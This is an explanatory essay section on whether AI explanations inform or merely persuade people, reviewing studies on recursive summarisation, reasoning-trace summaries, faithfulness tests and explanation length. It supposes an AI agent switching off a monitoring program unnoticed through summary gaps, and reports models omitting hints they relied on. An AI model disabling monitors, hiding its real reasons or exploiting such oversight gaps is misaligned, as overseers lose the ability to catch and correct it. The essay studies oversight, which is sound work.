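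Even a complete list would not show that the decisions are good. If a bank's model refused everyone born on a Tuesday, the date of birth would be a sufficient reason for each of those refusals. That reason would be exact, one feature long and easy to check, but it would not justify the refusals. The white lower half of a picture might similarly be a sufficient reason for a network to answer "husky". In both cases, the reason shows what triggered the decision, and someone who knows about loans or dogs can see that it is a bad reason. Short reasons are therefore often more useful for finding unjustified decisions than for justifying sound ones.

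To justify a refusal, the bank also needs evidence that people with low incomes and missed payments often fail to repay. The sufficient reason specifies exactly which group to study. But because the reason is sufficient, the model refuses everyone in that group, so the bank can't learn whether they would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway or uses records from before it adopted the model.

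## Do longer explanations and summaries inform people or only persuade them?

When someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it usually writes a few paragraphs of ordinary prose rather than a decision tree or a sufficient reason. This explanation isn't guaranteed to match the process that produced the answer, and the reader can't tell what it leaves out. The reader may become more confident without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

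Measuring how often readers accept a system's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones helps to separate informing from persuading. Suppose readers accept 60% of both without an explanation. If an explanation raises both rates to 80%, it has only persuaded them. If it raises acceptance of right answers to 80% and lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 40%, it has informed them. A survey that measures only how much people trust a system cannot distinguish these cases.

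### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI's GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, got round this limit by using a program to cut each book into passages and having the model summarise each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

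The researchers wanted to know how people could supervise work they had no time to check in full. During training, people compared each summary only with the text it directly summarised, so nobody had to read the book. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

Each stage shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of ten, a text of 100,000 words shrinks like this:

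| Level | Texts | Total words | Reading time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 passages of 1,000 words | 100,000 | 7 hours |
| First summaries | 100 of 100 words | 10,000 | 42 minutes |
| Second summaries | 10 of 100 words | 1,000 | 4 minutes |
| Final summary | 1 of 100 words | 100 | 25 seconds |

Suppose the text is a record of everything an AI agent did in a month, and one sentence records that the agent switched off a monitoring program. If the first summary of that passage omits the sentence, the model won't have it when writing the second summary or the final one. Both could still be faithful to the text they were based on, and a person who compared the final summary with the ten summaries it was written from would find nothing wrong. Even if each of the three stages keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches the final summary only 73% of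 the time.

Information that is spread thinly is even easier to lose. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which love or resentment builds through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. The agent's record might contain a hundred small departures from its instructions, one in each passage. Anyone who read the whole record would notice the pattern, but it might not appear in any summary.

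A model that sees only one passage can also misunderstand it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The passage alone did not make this clear, and the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

The researchers tested the finished system on 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries from any single stage, because they contained the errors of every stage below. In a separate test, another model answered questions about stories better from the summaries one level below the top than from the final summary.

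The intermediate summaries make it easy to trace a statement in the final summary back to its source. A reader goes through ten second-level summaries, ten first-level summaries and one original passage, which total 3,000 words and take about 13 minutes to read. But this works only for what the final summary mentions, so if it leaves out that the agent switched off its monitoring, the reader won't find out this way.

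### Letting the reader ask for more

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a tension between concise and accurate explanations. A simplified account of a complex model always differs from how the model works, so users have reason to wonder whether it hides something important. Weld and Bansal suggest making explanations interactive, so that users can "drill down until they are satisfied with their understanding".

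An interactive explanation has a clear advantage over a fixed summary because different readers need different details. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Pointing to the colour helps a reader who expected a chickadee, but a reader who wondered why the label wasn't "denim trousers" needs to hear about the wings and beak. An interactive explanation can give each reader a short answer to their own question.

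However, readers have to know where to look. The agent's record has 100 passages at the lowest level, and only one mentions the monitoring program. *Intelligent Drill-Down* (2026) lists similar difficulties in software for exploring data through charts, where users face too many paths and lose track of where they are as they move between levels.

Readers may also be satisfied too soon. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with prepared answers that supposedly came from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. When a wrong answer came with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it came with an explanation, 28% did. For right answers, the share fell from 71% to 28%. The explanations therefore reduced people's wish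 to ask more by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. A system that lets people ask for more detail until they are satisfied would not help the many who were already satisfied with a wrong answer.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many language models work towards an answer in a text called a reasoning trace before giving the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of this trace instead of the trace itself. The summary may not reflect the trace, and the trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

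*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence about the first of these gaps. Models often base an answer on a hint in the question without mentioning the hint in their traces. They can also keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. Traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs to write out the steps to solve the problem.

Training can improve a model's reasoning traces. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), researchers cut a model's trace short and had other models continue it to an answer. They rewarded the first model for writing reasoning that the others could follow. Accuracy and three measures of faithfulness improved on four sets of reasoning problems.

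The second gap has received less study, but research on summarising ordinary documents suggests that a summary's quality can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared several ways of prompting models to write summaries. When a method's summaries were closer to the reference summaries, they tended to be less factually faithful to the source (a correlation of −0.685). The reported p-value of 0.014 implies only about a dozen data points, so this pattern may not hold more widely.

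Palod and colleagues tested how traces and summaries affect readers. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They saw answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

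The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the raw trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
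|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers do not fit this well. People who saw raw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. The gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large with raw traces as with arguments on both sides. The study's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

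The groups were too small to rank the explanations by how much they helped. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so chance alone would typically produce differences of about seven percentage points between groups. The experiment does give some reason to think that explanations of any kind helped a little.

Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards. They gave raw traces, which came from the model that produced the answer, this rating only 56.5% of the time. Participants were more likely to accept an answer when they found the trace helpful, but less likely to judge the answer correctly. They accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not.

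### More words, more confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations in one experiment. 179 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

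People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The Bayes factors for these comparisons were over 100 and 25. A Bayes factor of 25 means the data are 25 times more likely if there is a real difference than if there is none. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

The extra words didn't help people recognise errors. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often people gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that length made no difference. Both figures may be low partly because the researchers assigned the wording at random, so an answer could be worded as certain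 when the model's confidence in it was low.

The probabilities that the models assigned to each possible answer gave much better information than their explanations did. On the same measure, these probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. In another experiment, people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

A smaller experiment suggests that a medium length might be best. In Friedman, Wang and colleagues' *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 professionals judged a model's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. The answers were 42 to 150 words long. In seven of them, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning above it intact.

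| Length of the model's answer | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Judged correctly when it was wrong (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% (13–42%) |
| Medium | 81% | 54% (36–71%) |
| Long | 80% | 31% (17–49%) |

People who tossed a coin would have caught half of the errors, so even those who read medium-length explanations did no better than chance. Each question also came with only one answer of one length. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, an average of two or three each, and the medium ones may have contained more obvious mistakes. Even if the pattern is real, the experiment does not support a recommended word count, because some explanations that Steyvers and colleagues classed as long would have been medium by Friedman and colleagues' standard.

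Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, suggest why longer explanations might persuade people. The short rule "an animal with a trunk is an elephant" works well. Adding great size, grey skin, tusks and big ears to the rule adds little to its accuracy, but gives a fuller picture and may seem more convincing. They also cite an older study in which medical experts rejected a program's rules for being too short.

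To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues used programs to generate 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that were usually about equally reliable. People recruited online made 1,002 judgements about which rule in a pair was more plausible. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between a rule's length and people's preference for it was 0.37 for rules about poisonous mushrooms and 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities. It was close to zero for traffic deaths and film ratings.

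Some participants may have misunderstood "and". A party for "friends and colleagues" is open to people who are only one of the two, so each added group lets in more people, whereas a logical rule covers fewer cases with each added condition. The researchers repeated the experiment with test questions that screened out people who made this mistake. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. However, the new questions raised the failure rate on the mushroom entry quiz from 13% to 44%, so the remaining participants may simply have been more careful.

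In another version, people also saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They preferred rules with a higher success rate but paid no clear attention to the number of films. Adding information to an explanation helps only if readers know how to weigh it. For example, one rule was right for 52% of 995 films and another for 53% of 55. The second rate comes from so few films that it could easily be off by seven percentage points, so its one-point advantage is meaningless.

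Longer explanations are not always more persuasive. Weld and Bansal describe research by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations with a single cause, even when one with two causes was more probable. The experiments with alien recommendations found that extra lines slow readers down, but an explanation that takes longer to use can still be more convincing.

### What models mention in their own explanations

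A longer explanation might still be worth reading if it included more of the factors that determined the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested this on 75 language models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer changed, a faithful explanation should mention the new word.

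In one example, researchers gave a model a text in which an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether this implied that the man was outdoors. The model assigned 99.8% probability to the answer that the text did not settle the question. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% probability to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. A reader would probably find this sensible, but it leaves out "greyish", the word that changed the answer.

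An earlier version of the test counted only how often explanations mentioned the words that mattered. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question, even though readers couldn't learn from this which words mattered. Later versions therefore also penalise models for mentioning words that made no difference.

That penalty can favour short explanations too strongly, because few of the randomly inserted words change a model's answer. On one set of questions, only 1.4% of the insertions changed a large model's answer. Suppose 14 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. A model's detailed explanations mention 12 of those 14 words and 296 of the other 986, while its concise ones mention 5 and 20. The correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned is about 0.14 for the detailed explanations and 0.25 for the concise ones. The concise explanations score higher even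 though they leave out nine of the 14 words that changed the answer.

Siegel and colleagues proposed a score that does not depend on how rare the important words are. It uses the shares of important and unimportant words that an explanation mentions. If we score each style in the made-up example separately, the detailed explanations get 0.78 and the concise ones 0.67, where 0.5 means the explanation carries no information. The full method asks each model for explanations of several lengths and combines the results. Asking for more detail generally makes a model mention more of both the important and the unimportant words, so readers of longer explanations have more to sort through.

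Larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family, and more accurate models scored higher on every measure. Earlier studies, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found larger models' reasoning less faithful. These findings could both be true, because the earlier studies tested whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A more capable model may not need written reasoning to answer an easy question, yet may still describe accurately which factors mattered.

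The result is encouraging for people who have to judge systems more capable than themselves, but it covers only everyday questions on which a model has no reason to hide anything. Siegel and colleagues warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness when people would object to a model's real reasons. The tests also check only whether an explanation mentions a word, not whether it describes the word's effect correctly.

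### Stating doubt, citing sources and arguing both sides

One remedy is for a model's wording to reflect its uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by analysing only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" for an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these judgements after collecting the data, so they did not test a system that words its answers this way.

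Recognising a doubtful answer did not help people find a better one. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and the matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. Across these experiments, when people replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Stating doubt is therefore most useful to someone who can consult an expert or postpone the decision.

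Kim and colleagues tested links to sources as well as explanations.

| What came with the answer | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | Confidence when the model was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Without explanations or sources, people adopted more wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made them more likely to adopt right answers and less likely to adopt wrong ones, so they did inform people. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this protection against wrong answers.

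Sources also made people more confident when the model was wrong, although fewer of them adopted its answer. Participants clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time, and some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but Kim and colleagues cite other research in which chatbots gave inaccurate or invented sources. Such sources could increase readers' confidence without helping them find errors.

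Contradictions within an explanation can help readers who notice them. People were less likely to adopt wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves than wrong answers with no explanation. One such answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. This result comes from only three questions, and the researchers had not introduced the contradictions deliberately. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, every planted error contradicted the reasoning above it, yet people often missed the errors.

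Readers can also compare an explanation with what they already know. Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia by adding up 56 components, each of which a doctor can view as a graph. One graph shows that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The researchers who built the model concluded that asthma patients had probably done better because they received prompt, aggressive treatment. The model was accurate on test data but could have dangerously underestimated the risk for an asthma patient who had not received such care. That one graph was enough to expose the problem because doctors already knew that asthma should make pneumonia more dangerous.

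Arguments for and against an answer could give readers without such knowledge something to compare. They resemble a debate, but nobody replies to either argument, and the reader has to weigh them as a whole instead of settling one disputed step. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both arguments accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, while people who saw no arguments accepted 54.2%. This was the experiment's most promising result for catching errors, but the difference could be due to chance.

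Half of the answers in that experiment were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from a real system. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and people who read arguments on both sides reject right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the experiment. They would reject 27 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 307 of the 950 right ones. An expert who checked all 334 rejected answers would find 27 errors, compared with about 17 in 334 answers chosen at random.
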